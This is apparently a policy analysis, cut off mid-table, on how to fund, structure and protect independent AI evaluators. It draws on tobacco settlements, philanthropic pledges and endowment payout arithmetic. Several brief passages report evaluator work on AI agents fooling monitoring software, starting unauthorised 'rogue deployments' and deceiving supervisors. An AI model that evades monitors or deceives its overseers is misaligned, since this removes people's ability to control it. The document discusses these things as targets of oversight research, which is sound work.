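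The advance also makes the contract easier to enforce. Suppose the fund has a 70% chance of winning the unpaid $60 million in court, after two years and $4 million of legal costs. The claim is worth about $38 million on average after costs, but a fund with $10 million left would have to stop most of its evaluations to pursue it. The developer knows this, so it can offer a small settlement. A fund with $30 million could keep its evaluators at work for most of the case.

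Paying early adds little to a developer's costs. If money earns 5% a year, paying three years' worth at signing raises the present cost of the whole pledge from $90.9 million to $93.7 million, and the fund can earn the interest the developer gives up. A developer that refuses to pay in advance is probably more concerned about being able to back out than about the extra $2.8 million.

### Promises that AI companies changed

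In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

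OpenAI's promise had no yearly schedule, so it is hard to name a date on which the company broke it. The recipients were also OpenAI's own employees, who were poorly placed to sue. A pledge of computing power to outside evaluators would need to specify the type of chip, the number of hours and the delivery dates.

Anthropic changed its promises through a formal procedure. In September 2023 it published a safety policy that introduced "AI Safety Levels", with stricter precautions for more dangerous models, and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force gave only general thresholds for level 4, not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in 2023.

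Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 version in October 2024, and that any change needs board approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete found the change discussed in a marked-up document on Anthropic's website, but not flagged in the main list of versions.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over competitors. There is a serious argument for this, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on, but competition was also the pressure the pledge most needed to withstand.

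These examples show that a public promise offers little assurance when the company that made it can also amend it. None of the promises was a contract to pay evaluators, though, so the companies might still honor one.

### The Giving Pledge

Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, in life or at death. The pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, is not legally binding. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) examined how far the signatories had got in keeping it in *The Giving Pledge at 15*. Their employer, the Institute for Policy Studies, is a progressive think tank that campaigns for changes to charity law.

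Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year, only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half of their wealth. They had given an estimated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, according to InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett’s Giving Pledge is 15 years old*.

The other living signatories can still keep their promise in their wills, so the record of those who have died is a fairer test. Fortune (2025) reported from the study that eight of the 22 deceased signatories had fulfilled the pledge. One of them was Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune.

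Even when donors keep their promises, the money can be slow to reach working charities. Almost 80% of gifts from the Giving Pledge's original signatories went to their own foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). People can also give a lot without signing. George Soros never signed, but Forbes estimates that he has given away 76% of his net worth, compared with 30% for Buffett, who has given more in dollars (both estimates cited in Fortune, 2026).

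VandeHei and Allen estimate that Anthropic, its founders and its employees have earmarked roughly 20% of the company for the public good. Evaluators can't include any of that in their budgets until a charity owns the shares and agrees to pay the evaluators.

### The tobacco settlement's market-share clause

In November 1998 the largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits brought by most of the states. Among other things, they agreed to fund a new foundation to discourage young people from smoking. It began in 1999 as the American Legacy Foundation and is now called Truth Initiative. The California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* gives the foundation three streams of money.

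| Stream | Amount | Payment dates | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base payments | $25 million a year | Ten payments, 1999 to 2008 | Nothing |
| Public education fund | $250 million, then $300 million a year | 1999, then 2000 to 2003 | After the first payment, lower cigarette sales and disputes over earlier payments |
| Supplemental payments | $300 million a year | From April 2004, with no end date | Nothing is due unless the signatories held at least 99.05% of the market in the previous year |

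The first two streams came to about $1.7 billion before adjustments. The third, potentially the largest, provided $300 million a year but "only lasted five years" because it depended on market share, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement (the MSA)*. Had the companies met the market-share condition every year from 2004 to 2026, they would have owed another $6.9 billion before adjustments.

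The settlement made the condition hard to meet. Signatories had to pay the states billions of dollars a year, while other manufacturers did not, so the others could sell cigarettes more cheaply and take some of the market. The negotiators knew this, and the settlement provides for the "disadvantages" that signatories might suffer because of it.

The states protected their own payments much better. If the signatories lose up to two percentage points of market share from their 1997 level, the states' payments don't change. Beyond that, each point lost cuts the payments by 3% at first, and only if independent economists find that the settlement was a significant cause. A state can avoid the cut by passing and enforcing a law that removes the advantage of companies that didn't sign. For the foundation, a fall from 99.05% to 99% meant losing the full $300 million. If its payments had followed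 market share, it would have received $297 million. The foundation did not yet exist when the states and companies signed, so it could not bargain for itself.

The rest of the agreement was strong, and a company could not withhold payment over an advertisement it disliked. The companies paid into escrow, and any state that had settled could ask a court to order payment and then to punish a company that disobeyed. State officials chose six of the foundation's eleven directors, and those six chose the other five, so the companies appointed none.

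But each company owed only its own share. If one failed, the others did not have to cover its payments, and a company whose market share fell to zero owed nothing the next year. A company's parent and sister companies weren't liable for its debts either. Terms like these would leave a small AI fund badly exposed, so it should ask each parent company for a guarantee.

A similar market-share clause would be risky in AI. If the six signatories of the White House accord promised to pay only while they held 99% of the market, a single successful newcomer could end the fund's income while adding models that need evaluating.

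### Philip Morris International's twelve-year pledge

In September 2017 Philip Morris International (PMI), which makes Marlboro cigarettes, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new nonprofit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Meyer (2017), in *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight*, noted that PMI was its only contributor. The foundation said it expected other donors, but none contributed.

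The payments soon fell behind the promise. The table is based on Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, which draws on the foundation's tax returns and agreements. Tobacco Tactics belongs to a University of Bath research group that is highly critical of the tobacco industry.

| Year | Pledge of 2017 | Amended pledge of 2020 | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $80 million | – | $80 million |
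| 2019 | $80 million | – | $80 million |
| 2020 | $80 million | $45 million | $45 million |
| 2021 | $80 million | $45 million | $40 million |
| 2022 | $80 million | $35 million | $17.5 million |
| 2023 | $80 million | $35 million | $140 million |
| 2024 to 2029 | $80 million a year | $35 million a year | Nothing |

Tobacco Tactics gives two figures for PMI's 2022 payment, $35 million and $17.5 million. The second is more likely to be correct. With it, the payments add up to $402.5 million, close to the $407 million that Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* reports from the tax returns for 2017 to 2023. By either total, the foundation received about 42% of the original $960 million.

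PMI's pledge was a signed multi-year contract, but the two sides could amend it, and a foundation with one donor was unlikely to sue that donor. The tobacco settlement avoided this problem by letting the states enforce it. An AI fund could likewise let an outside party sue a developer that stops paying.

The 2020 amendment also changed the agreement's description of the foundation from "free from influence" to "free from improper influence", and added that it could exchange information with PMI. Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019), in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’*, had already found multiple loopholes in the original documents, particularly on conflicts of interest, and concluded that the foundation could not be regarded as independent.

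Philip Morris International (PMI) and the foundation ended their relationship with an agreement dated 29 September 2023. PMI had paid $17.5 million in July and added a final $122.5 million under the agreement. The University of Bath (2023) calculated that this would fund the foundation for seven more years, while Asian Trader put it at about three and a half. Both are right, because the first assumes the $17.5 million a year that PMI had recently been paying and the second assumes the $35 million a year it had pledged. In its 2023 results, PMI listed the termination as a cost of $0.07 a share, against earnings of $5.02 a share.

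Clifford Douglas, a veteran anti-smoking campaigner who became the foundation's chief executive at that time, said he had made PMI "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", Vaping Post (2024) reported. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would no longer take tobacco money. Expose Tobacco's *Foundation For A Smoke-Free World Tax Return Suggests Little Has Changed* (2024), from a watchdog funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies, objected that nobody had disclosed what PMI got in return and that the bylaws did not clearly define the new promise.

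The foundation now funds itself mainly from investments that it bought with PMI's money. Its assets fell from about $129.3 million at the end of 2024 to $115.4 million a year later, according to Tobacco Tactics. At that pace the money would last about eight more years. The foundation reported only about $40,000 in new contributions on its tax returns for those two years.

The final payment gave the foundation security that the 12-year pledge had not, because PMI can no longer punish it by cutting its income. But the payment did little for the foundation's reputation. In June 2024 the World Health Organization repeated that it would not work with the foundation and advised governments not to either. Evaluators that want an AI developer's money without its influence should ask for an irrevocable transfer at the start, rather than after six years of depending on yearly payments.

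### The case against irrevocability

An irrevocable gift can keep funding a bad purpose long after people have recognized the problem. The Smoke-Free World foundation's founding certificate committed it to research on alternatives to cigarettes and on "tobacco harm reduction". A critique by the McCabe Centre, which works on law and cancer, argued that this left no room for preventing people from taking up smoking or helping them quit without a substitute. PMI sells such substitutes. According to Tobacco Tactics, PMI had to keep paying only while the foundation's purpose stayed the same, so the foundation would have lost its income if it had changed that purpose.

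The Legacy Foundation had a better purpose, but the settlement barred it from using the public education money for "vilification" of any person or company. Cigarette companies used this rule to try to stop some of its advertisements, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. One of them, Lorillard, lost its case in Delaware's Supreme Court in 2006, but the foundation had to spend years defending itself.

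A narrowly worded AI fund could also be too rigid as needs change. One set up in 2023 to test chatbots shortly before release could not have paid for embedded evaluators in 2026. If the trustees keep funding a friend's outdated benchmark, contributors who can't withdraw can't protest by withholding money. Some companies will also give less if they can't get the money back. A developer that would sign a five-year contract for $100 million might transfer only $40 million irrevocably.

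Most of these objections concern how the fund uses the money, which can stay flexible without letting the payer take the money back. An ordinary majority of the board could change testing methods and priorities. Changing the purpose might require seven of nine members to vote for it twice, a year apart, and an outside scientific body to consent. The founding document should say that no money goes back to contributors and no contributor approves findings, and that neither rule can be amended. Contributors should have no vote on any amendment, given how much PMI and its foundation changed with the word "improper".

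These rules have drawbacks. A year's delay is a long time in AI, and a seven-vote threshold lets three members block a sensible change. But with a lower threshold, a developer would need fewer allies on the board to turn the fund towards harmless questions.

A sunset date limits the damage from a purpose that goes wrong, because the fund must close or win renewal by a set year. Any money left should go to a charity named in advance, since contributors who expected it back would have a reason to keep the fund idle. But a fund that is about to close can't offer evaluators long careers, and good staff may leave two or three years before it does. Trustees who want the fund to continue will also be looking for new contributions, which gives them a reason to please the developers. The FDA's drug fees, which must be renewed every five years, have the same weakness.

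A sunset after 15 or 20 years would create that pressure less often than a five-year sunset. The board could still update its methods in the meantime, so the fund would not have to keep paying for tests designed for the models of 2026.

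## Turning capital into a yearly evaluation budget

How much capital an evaluation fund needs depends on what evaluation costs, how fast that cost rises and how long the fund has to last. The amount ranges from a few hundred million dollars to several billion, and most of the difference comes from cost growth.

### What a year of evaluation costs

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. No employee listed there earned more than about $275,000, including benefits and pay from a related organisation. That would no longer be enough for technical staff, to whom METR (2026) offered between $285,548 and $503,116 a year, and possibly much more for exceptional researchers. METR competes with AI developers for these people but, as a nonprofit, can't offer them shares.

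The middle of that range is about $394,000. METR's *Careers* also lists matching pension contributions of up to 8% of salary, health insurance and two meals a day. With benefits and payroll taxes, a technical employee probably costs around $500,000 a year.

Security engineers cost more. METR offered $328,000 to $579,000 for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. It also looked for a security chief to manage a team of engineers and contractors and defend against insiders and well-resourced attackers.

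Computing is the hardest cost to estimate, because METR gets a lot of it as free tokens from the companies it assesses, and these probably don't appear in its tax return. A fund that wants evaluators to be independent should budget for buying tokens, though there is little public information on what that would cost. Epoch AI received a separate $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026, but an evaluator that runs thousands of long agent tests could need several times as much.

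The table gives an illustrative budget for one large evaluator or several small ones. The technical and security salaries are based on METR's job advertisements, and the other figures are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 60 people at $500,000 | $30 million |
| Operations, policy and legal staff | 16 people at $250,000 | $4 million |
| Security | 6 engineers at $570,000, plus equipment and outside testing | $5 million |
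| Computing | $100,000 for each technical employee | $6 million |
| Outside lawyers, insurance and additions to a legal reserve | | $2 million |
| Offices, travel and accounting | | $3 million |
| Total | 82 people | $50 million |

This comes to about $610,000 per person, compared with $460,000 at AVERI, which doesn't run large tests of its own. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its assessment of four developers, which used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks. As part of it, a researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents. With 82 people, evaluators could plausibly do work like this at several developers every year.

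The legal reserve needs money at the start because a lawsuit could cost millions in the fund's first year, before the yearly additions have built up. The fund might set aside $10 million for the reserve in addition to its corpus.

### How fast the cost could grow

METR's April 2025 advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* offered a salary of $240,558 to $318,138. By July, an advertisement with the same title, for METR's platform team, offered 7% more. METR offered research staff $250,000 to $450,000 in March 2026, and both ends of that range were 12% to 14% higher by June. The jobs differ somewhat, so these figures don't give a reliable rate of salary growth, but they make 2% a year look too low for the near future.

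Evaluators also have to do more work as models improve. METR is best known for measuring models' "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. METR has said that this test is close to saturation, meaning that it will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and that a replacement is in development. A task that takes an expert a week costs more to design and check than one that takes an hour.

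Salaries can't grow faster than the rest of the economy forever, but they could for as long as the AI boom lasts, which may be most of the period a donor cares about.

### The corpus for a permanent budget

Let B be the cost of the first year's evaluations, which the fund pays a year from now. Let r be the yearly return on its investments after fees, and g the yearly growth in costs, both including inflation. To pay B in a year's time, the fund needs B ÷ (1 + r) today. The second year costs B(1 + g), but the money for it can grow for two years. Adding up every future year gives

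B ÷ (1 + r) + B(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)² + B(1 + g)² ÷ (1 + r)³ + … = B ÷ (r − g)

With B = $50 million, r = 6% and g = 2%, the corpus is

$50 million ÷ (0.06 − 0.02) = $1.25 billion

In the first year, this corpus earns $75 million. The fund spends $50 million and keeps $25 million. The corpus therefore grows by 2%, just enough to cover the 2% rise in costs in the second year. The payout rate is 4%, which is r − g.

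Small changes in g make a large difference.

| Yearly growth in costs | Corpus needed for $50 million a year |
|---|---|
| 2% | $1.25 billion |
| 3% | $1.67 billion |
| 4% | $2.5 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion |
| 6% or more | No finite sum is enough |

The last row follows from the series above, in which each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r). When g is below r, the terms shrink and their total approaches a limit. When g equals r, every year costs $47.2 million in today's money, so the total grows without limit. When g is above r, later years cost more in today's money than earlier ones. A $1.25 billion corpus would last 26 years if costs grew by 6% a year, and 12 years if they grew by 20%.

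A permanent fund could cover costs that grow fast for a limited time, but it would need a lot of capital. If costs rose by 20% a year for the first ten years of payments and by 2% after that, the fund would need about $4.6 billion.

### A fund that spends everything in ten years

A spend-down fund has to cover only the first T years, so it needs

B[1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))ᵀ] ÷ (r − g)

This is the permanent corpus minus the part that would have paid for the years after T. The formula also works when g is above r, because the top and bottom are then both negative. (If g equals r exactly, the fund needs T × B ÷ (1 + r).) With g = 20%, T = 10 and the other values unchanged,

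$50 million × (1 − 3.457) ÷ (−0.14) ≈ $880 million

The yearly budget would rise from $50 million to $258 million by the tenth year, and the fund would spend $1.3 billion in total. It would still hold about two-thirds of its starting capital after seven years, so a late market crash could leave too little money for the most expensive years. Safer investments would reduce that risk but earn less. At a 4% return, the fund would need to start with about $995 million.

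The next table compares three ways of using the same $1.25 billion at a 6% return.

| Plan | First-year budget | Tenth-year budget | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent endowment, costs grow 2% | $50 million | $60 million | $1.52 billion |
| Ten-year fund, costs grow 2% | $157 million | $187 million | Nothing |
| Ten-year fund, costs grow 20% | $71 million | $367 million | Nothing |

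The main argument for spending down is that the riskiest years may come soon. At 2% cost growth, a permanent endowment spends only 32% of its present value in the first ten years and keeps the rest for later evaluations. That pace makes sense if evaluation will matter about as much in 2050 as in 2030. A donor who thinks most of the benefit will come within a decade should spend much faster.

Some evidence suggests urgency. METR concluded in its progress report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without permission), but not to hide a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

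However, a ten-year fund might struggle to spend its money well. A first-year budget of $157 million would pay for about 257 people, more than five times METR's current staff, and METR already has trouble hiring. Dangerous models will presumably still exist after ten years, and a developer that dislikes the evaluators could wait for the money to run out. A permanent fund would also have more time to correct early mistakes.

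For AI evaluation, the spend-down fund still looks like the better choice, mainly because a permanent one depends on cost growth staying well below investment returns. A levy on developers could take over later, since its income could grow with the industry. A $1.25 billion fund could also combine spending down with a permanent endowment. It could put about $880 million toward the first ten years, with costs growing by 20% a year, and invest the rest. The invested money would grow to about $670 million, but at a 4% payout rate it would provide only $27 million a year, about a tenth of the final year's budget.

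### Payout rules when markets fall

Investment returns vary from year to year rather than holding steady at 6%, so a permanent fund needs a rule for how much to spend annually. The simplest is to spend 4% of the corpus's value at the start of each year. This rule can never exhaust the corpus, but when a market fall shrinks the corpus, the next evaluation budget shrinks by the same percentage.

Smoothing spreads the effect over several years. One common method applies the 4% to the corpus's average value over the last three years. Another bases most of the budget on last year's budget plus inflation, and the rest on the corpus's current value. Yale University's endowment has used a rule of this kind. The fund could also ignore the market and raise the budget by 2% every year.

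The table applies all four rules to a $1.25 billion fund whose value had held steady before the market fell. The weighted rule adds 70% of last year's budget, after a 2% increase, to 30% of the budget the 4% rule would give. The fund pays out each year's budget at the end of that year.

| Year | Market return | 4% of current value | 4% of three-year average | Weighted rule | 2% more every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
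| 1 | −20% | $50.0 million | $50.0 million | $50.0 million | $50.0 million |
| 2 | −20% | $38.0 million | $46.0 million | $47.1 million | $51.0 million |
| 3 | −10% | $28.9 million | $38.9 million | $42.2 million | $52.0 million |
| 4 | +5% | $24.8 million | $30.2 million | $37.3 million | $53.1 million |
| 5 | +10% | $25.1 million | $25.6 million | $33.7 million | $54.1 million |
| Corpus after year 5 | | $665 million | $638 million | $618 million | $564 million |

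Under the simplest rule, evaluators lose $12 million in the second year, enough to pay about 20 people. With a three-year average they lose $4 million, and might avoid layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Smoothing gives evaluators more time to adjust, but by the fifth year the two budgets are almost the same.

The fixed budget spares evaluators any cuts for five years but then puts the fund at risk. The payout rate would be close to 10% in the sixth year, and even with steady 6% returns the money would run out in about 14 more years. A fund that wanted a steady budget could instead keep a separate cash reserve. Under the three-year average rule, a reserve of about $59 million would have kept the budget at $50 million in all five years.

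The fund's legal form can interfere with these rules. A private foundation must pay out 5% a year, so with a 6% return its capital would grow by only about 1%, too slowly to keep up with costs rising even 2% a year. A public charity could keep its payout to 4%.

### When the corpus consists of developers' shares

The decline in the table's falling-market case would be mild for a single technology company's shares. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Anthropic's shares have been volatile since they began trading at $111.50 in November 2026. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $126.00 on 4 December, according to the German stock-market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

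If the whole $1.25 billion corpus were in one developer's shares and their price fell by 60%, $500 million would remain. At a 4% payout rate, the budget would fall from $50 million to $20 million, and the fund could pay about 33 people instead of 82. The shares would have to rise by 150% to recover. If the fund kept spending $50 million a year, increased by 2% annually, it would run out of money in about 13 years even if it earned 6% a year after the fall.

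The fall could also come at a bad time. A developer whose shares have dropped by 60% is likely to be cutting costs, possibly including its own safety testing, while millions of people still use its models.

The shares would also give trustees a financial interest in good news about the developer. Every 1% rise in the share price would add $12.5 million to the fund and $500,000 a year to the budget, about the cost of one researcher. If the trustees expected a report to lower the share price by 5%, they would expect publishing it to cost the fund $62.5 million. They could sincerely believe that the money would do more good spent on evaluations than the report would.

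Another problem is that evaluators working inside a listed company may learn of a serious flaw months before the public does. If they tell the trustees, insider trading law generally bars the trustees from selling the shares until the information is public, and by then the price may have fallen. Selling early would look as if the fund had profited from confidential findings.

A fund has good reason to keep some AI shares, a strategy philanthropists call mission hedging. If AI companies do well, their shares rise, but so do researchers' salaries and the need for evaluation, so the fund would have more money when its costs were highest. If the shares crashed, salaries might fall too. The hedge works only partly, because salaries don't closely follow share prices and rarely fall by 60% in a year, as shares can. A fund that wanted this protection could buy a small stake in a broad technology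 index that excludes the developers it evaluates.

### Selling, waiting or hedging

A fund that receives developers' shares could sell them at once, sell them in stages, or keep them and buy protection against a fall in price, such as a put option, which is a contract giving the fund the right to sell the shares at a fixed price until a set date.

Suppose the fund receives $1.25 billion of shares, and the price either falls or rises by 60% in equal steps over a year. In the staged sale, the fund sells a quarter of the shares immediately and another quarter every four months. The put option lets the fund sell its shares at 80% of the starting price and costs an assumed 15% of the shares' value. The figures ignore interest and tax, and the budgets assume a 4% payout rate.

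| Choice | Capital after a 60% fall | Budget | Capital after a 60% rise | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the shares | $500 million | $20 million | $2 billion | $80 million |
| Sell at once | $1.25 billion | $50 million | $1.25 billion | $50 million |
| Sell in four stages | $875 million | $35 million | $1.63 billion | $65 million |
| Keep the shares and buy a put option | $813 million | $32.5 million | $1.81 billion | $72.5 million |

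Selling at once is the only choice that guarantees the $50 million budget. It also ends the trustees' financial interest in the share price, whereas a fund with a put option still gains if the price rises. The option would expire after a year, and the fund would have to buy another.

The fund has little need to sell in stages, as large holders often do to avoid pushing the price down. At $126 a share, $1.25 billion is about 9.9 million shares, or 4% of the average daily trading volume of about 244 million reported in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. Trading will probably slow as the excitement of the listing fades, but the fund could still sell within days.

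Trustees may be more worried about selling too early. MarketBeat reported that Anthropic's chief financial officer sold 830,000 shares for $75 million on 27 November. A week later, the shares were worth $105 million. A trustee who sold a fund's shares that day might now face criticism, although nobody could have known that the price would rise. A written policy of selling every donated share as soon as the law and the gift's terms allow would protect trustees from such criticism, and from suspicion that they used inside information to choose the date.

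Sometimes the fund can't sell donated shares immediately. After the Anthropic listing, most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the shares have to wait up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some may sell part of their holdings earlier. Restrictions like these usually still apply after the shares are given to a charity, and they often forbid hedging as well. A donor could take on the risk of the delay by promising a fixed sum in dollars and adding more shares or cash if the price falls before the fund can sell.

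If the fund has to sell in stages, it should fix the dates and amounts in writing before its evaluators start work at the company. It can put the proceeds into a broad mix of shares and bonds. The fund will still hold some AI companies, since they make up a large part of most stock indexes. But if a quarter of the portfolio were in AI companies and those holdings fell by 60%, the fund would lose 15% of its capital, and a $50 million budget would fall to $42.5 million.

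### Compared with a 5% stake in Anthropic

In October 2026, VandeHei and Allen calculated that Anthropic's 5% commitment to its Public Benefit Fund would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic briefly reached that valuation a month later. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the company was valued at about $2 trillion at the first trade.

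The stake was worth only about $94 billion at that moment, because Anthropic had calculated the 5% from its share count at the end of June, before the listing created new shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's share-sale filing, that the company has already contributed the shares to the fund. They were worth $63 billion at the low on 25 November and $107 billion at the close on 4 December. A budget of 4% of their value would have risen from $2.5 billion to $4.3 billion in those nine days.

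Each of the evaluation funds described above would need only a small part of $100 billion.

| Fund | Capital needed | Share of $100 billion | Share after a 60% price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, costs grow 20% | $880 million | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Permanent, costs grow 2% | $1.25 billion | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Permanent, costs grow 20% for ten years, then 2% | $4.6 billion | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Even the largest of these funds would need less than 5% of the stake. At a 4% payout rate, the whole $100 billion would provide $4 billion a year, enough to fund more than 6,500 people at $610,000 each, far more than the number of qualified evaluators in the field.

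None of this money is available to evaluators yet. Canelakes found no timetable for distributing the Public Benefit Fund's shares, and Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders' separate pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

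## Choosing, paying and protecting the evaluators

Even a fund that developers don't control needs their cooperation, which gives developers many chances to influence an evaluation. Suppose a fund with $50 million a year wants to know whether a developer's newest model would deceive the people supervising it. At $610,000 per person per year, five people working for twelve weeks would cost about $700,000. The table follows this evaluation from start to finish.

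| Step | Who decides | How the developer could still gain influence |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A body separate from the fund | Lobby for entry rules that favour evaluators it likes |
| Conflict check | The fund's conflicts officer | Offer jobs to the evaluator's staff after the check |
| Assignment | A random draw among qualified evaluators | Reject strict evaluators as "security risks" |
| Fee | The fund, from a published scale | Give the evaluator free computing on top of the fee |
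| Access agreement | The fund and the developer, before the draw | Define the "relevant" records narrowly |
| Work | The evaluator | Answer requests slowly until the twelve weeks are over |
| Publication | The evaluator, with an arbitrator for disputed redactions | Call embarrassing facts trade secrets |
| Review of the evaluator | A second evaluator, also drawn at random | Complain only about evaluators that find problems |

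### Accreditation and the conflict check

An accrediting body decides whether an evaluator is competent to do a certain kind of work. It should be separate from the fund, because otherwise one board could deny an evaluator both accreditation and funding. Brundage and colleagues recommend a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialties. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit like the American audit regulator, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards, so a White House that wanted lenient standards could use that power to press for them.

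California's two new laws are a first step. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the independent verification organisations as "effectively super-auditors" that can judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. The state's register of AI auditors will show who is in the market but not how good they are. An accrediting body could test each applicant's ability by giving it a model in which researchers had hidden a known flaw.

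Strict entry rules can also help developers. An accreditation rule requiring ten years of auditing experience, for example, would admit large consulting firms but exclude METR, which was founded in 2022. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November what should count as an adequate AI audit, and developers have an interest in what the group recommends.

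METR's policy is a reasonable starting point for the conflict check. METR tries to remove conflicts and discloses the rest. Staff also write down what each person with a conflict contributed to the work before they apply the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman borrowed.

METR judges its own conflicts of interest, which is a weakness. Under a fund, an officer who works for neither the evaluator nor the developer could apply the same test to every evaluator. The officer should ask about shares, recent jobs, current job applications, donors and free computing. Koivula and Tlaie add bonuses tied to an AI company's financial performance. The officer should also ask about government clients, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. METR, for example, gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

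A fund can take some ready-made terms from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. The Forum cites it as an example of how to codify conditions like those in its open letter, including the condition on independence. METR used AEF-1 for its May report on four developers. SecureBio and Transluce have also adopted it, Transluce for an evaluation concerning mental health.

AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can look for an evaluator that accepts weaker terms. A fund could prevent this in the work it pays for by requiring the standard in every contract, so that evaluators would gain nothing by accepting less.

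### Four ways to assign an evaluator

In the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, a federal clearinghouse would "neutrally mediate" the assignment of accredited auditors to developers. It would also oversee the auditing firms and support new ones, which matters because a neutral body can do little with only one firm to choose from. The clearinghouse would still need a method for assigning auditors, and the obvious methods have different weaknesses.

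A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick one that knows its systems and that it trusts with secrets, but it can also pick the most lenient one. Even a right to reject one candidate without giving a reason would let the developer avoid the strictest evaluator. If the evaluator is drawn at random from five qualified candidates, each has a 20% chance of getting the work, but the strictest has no chance if the developer always rejects it. A fund should therefore allow objections only for listed reasons, such as a past leak, and have someone else rule on them.

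In competitive bidding, the fund describes the question and evaluators propose a method and a price. This can produce better ideas than the fund would have had. But evaluators can win with a low price by planning too little work, and a developer can help its favourite evaluator bid less by giving it free computing. The fund could instead fix the price and let evaluators compete only on method. The judges will still know most of the bidders, because the field is small.

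Under rotation, an evaluator assesses one developer for a fixed time and then has to leave. This keeps them from becoming too friendly, but the developer can see who is coming next and prepare for that evaluator's usual tests. Each new team also needs time to learn the company's systems. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who normally stay at one site for no more than seven years.

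People in company auditing long argued about rotation, which requires companies to change audit firms periodically. In 2011 the American audit regulator asked for comments on the idea, and the European Commission proposed a six-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same company. According to FM Magazine's *US audit firm rotation alternatives emerge in hearings*, members of corporate audit committees, who oversee auditors for the board, opposed rotation and said their oversight had improved a lot since 2002. Other speakers suggested requiring rotation only for the largest companies, or letting a company explain why it had kept its auditor. The EU later settled on a basic limit of ten years, and the American regulator dropped the idea.

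A random draw is the hardest method for a developer to influence. An evaluator's last report doesn't affect its chance of getting the next contract, and the developer can't court the next evaluator in advance because nobody knows which one will be drawn. The developer can still try to influence the list from which the fund draws. It could even create a conflict of interest to get a strict evaluator excluded, for example by offering its lead researcher a job just before the draw. The fund should therefore exclude only the person with the conflict, not the whole organisation, unless the conflict affects the organisation's leaders or income.

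Reformers have proposed similar changes for company audits. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, considered having a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurer assign auditors. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, suggested that the audit regulator collect audit fees along with its own levy. He said the regulator could also make a company change its auditor after a very bad audit, an idea he credited to a former SEC chairman, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former SEC chief accountant how auditor fees are paid should be changed*. Companies in the United States still choose and pay their auditors, so neither assigning auditors nor collecting their fees through the regulator has been tried there.

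### When few evaluators are qualified

Random assignment works poorly if few evaluators can do the job. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed the known third-party evaluators of large-scale AI risks in September 2023, they found six. Only one, the RAND Corporation, worked on biological risks, so a random draw for a biology evaluation would have had only one candidate. The field has grown since, but embedded work on a developer's most advanced models still needs skills that few people outside the developers have.

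Suppose three evaluators can test a model for deception. If the model has a serious flaw, evaluator A has an 80% chance of finding it, B 60% and C 40%. But A employs many of the developer's former staff and would report only 70% of the flaws it found, compared with 95% for B and C. The chance that readers learn of the flaw from A is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

| How the fund assigns the work | Chance that a report reveals the flaw |
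|---|---|
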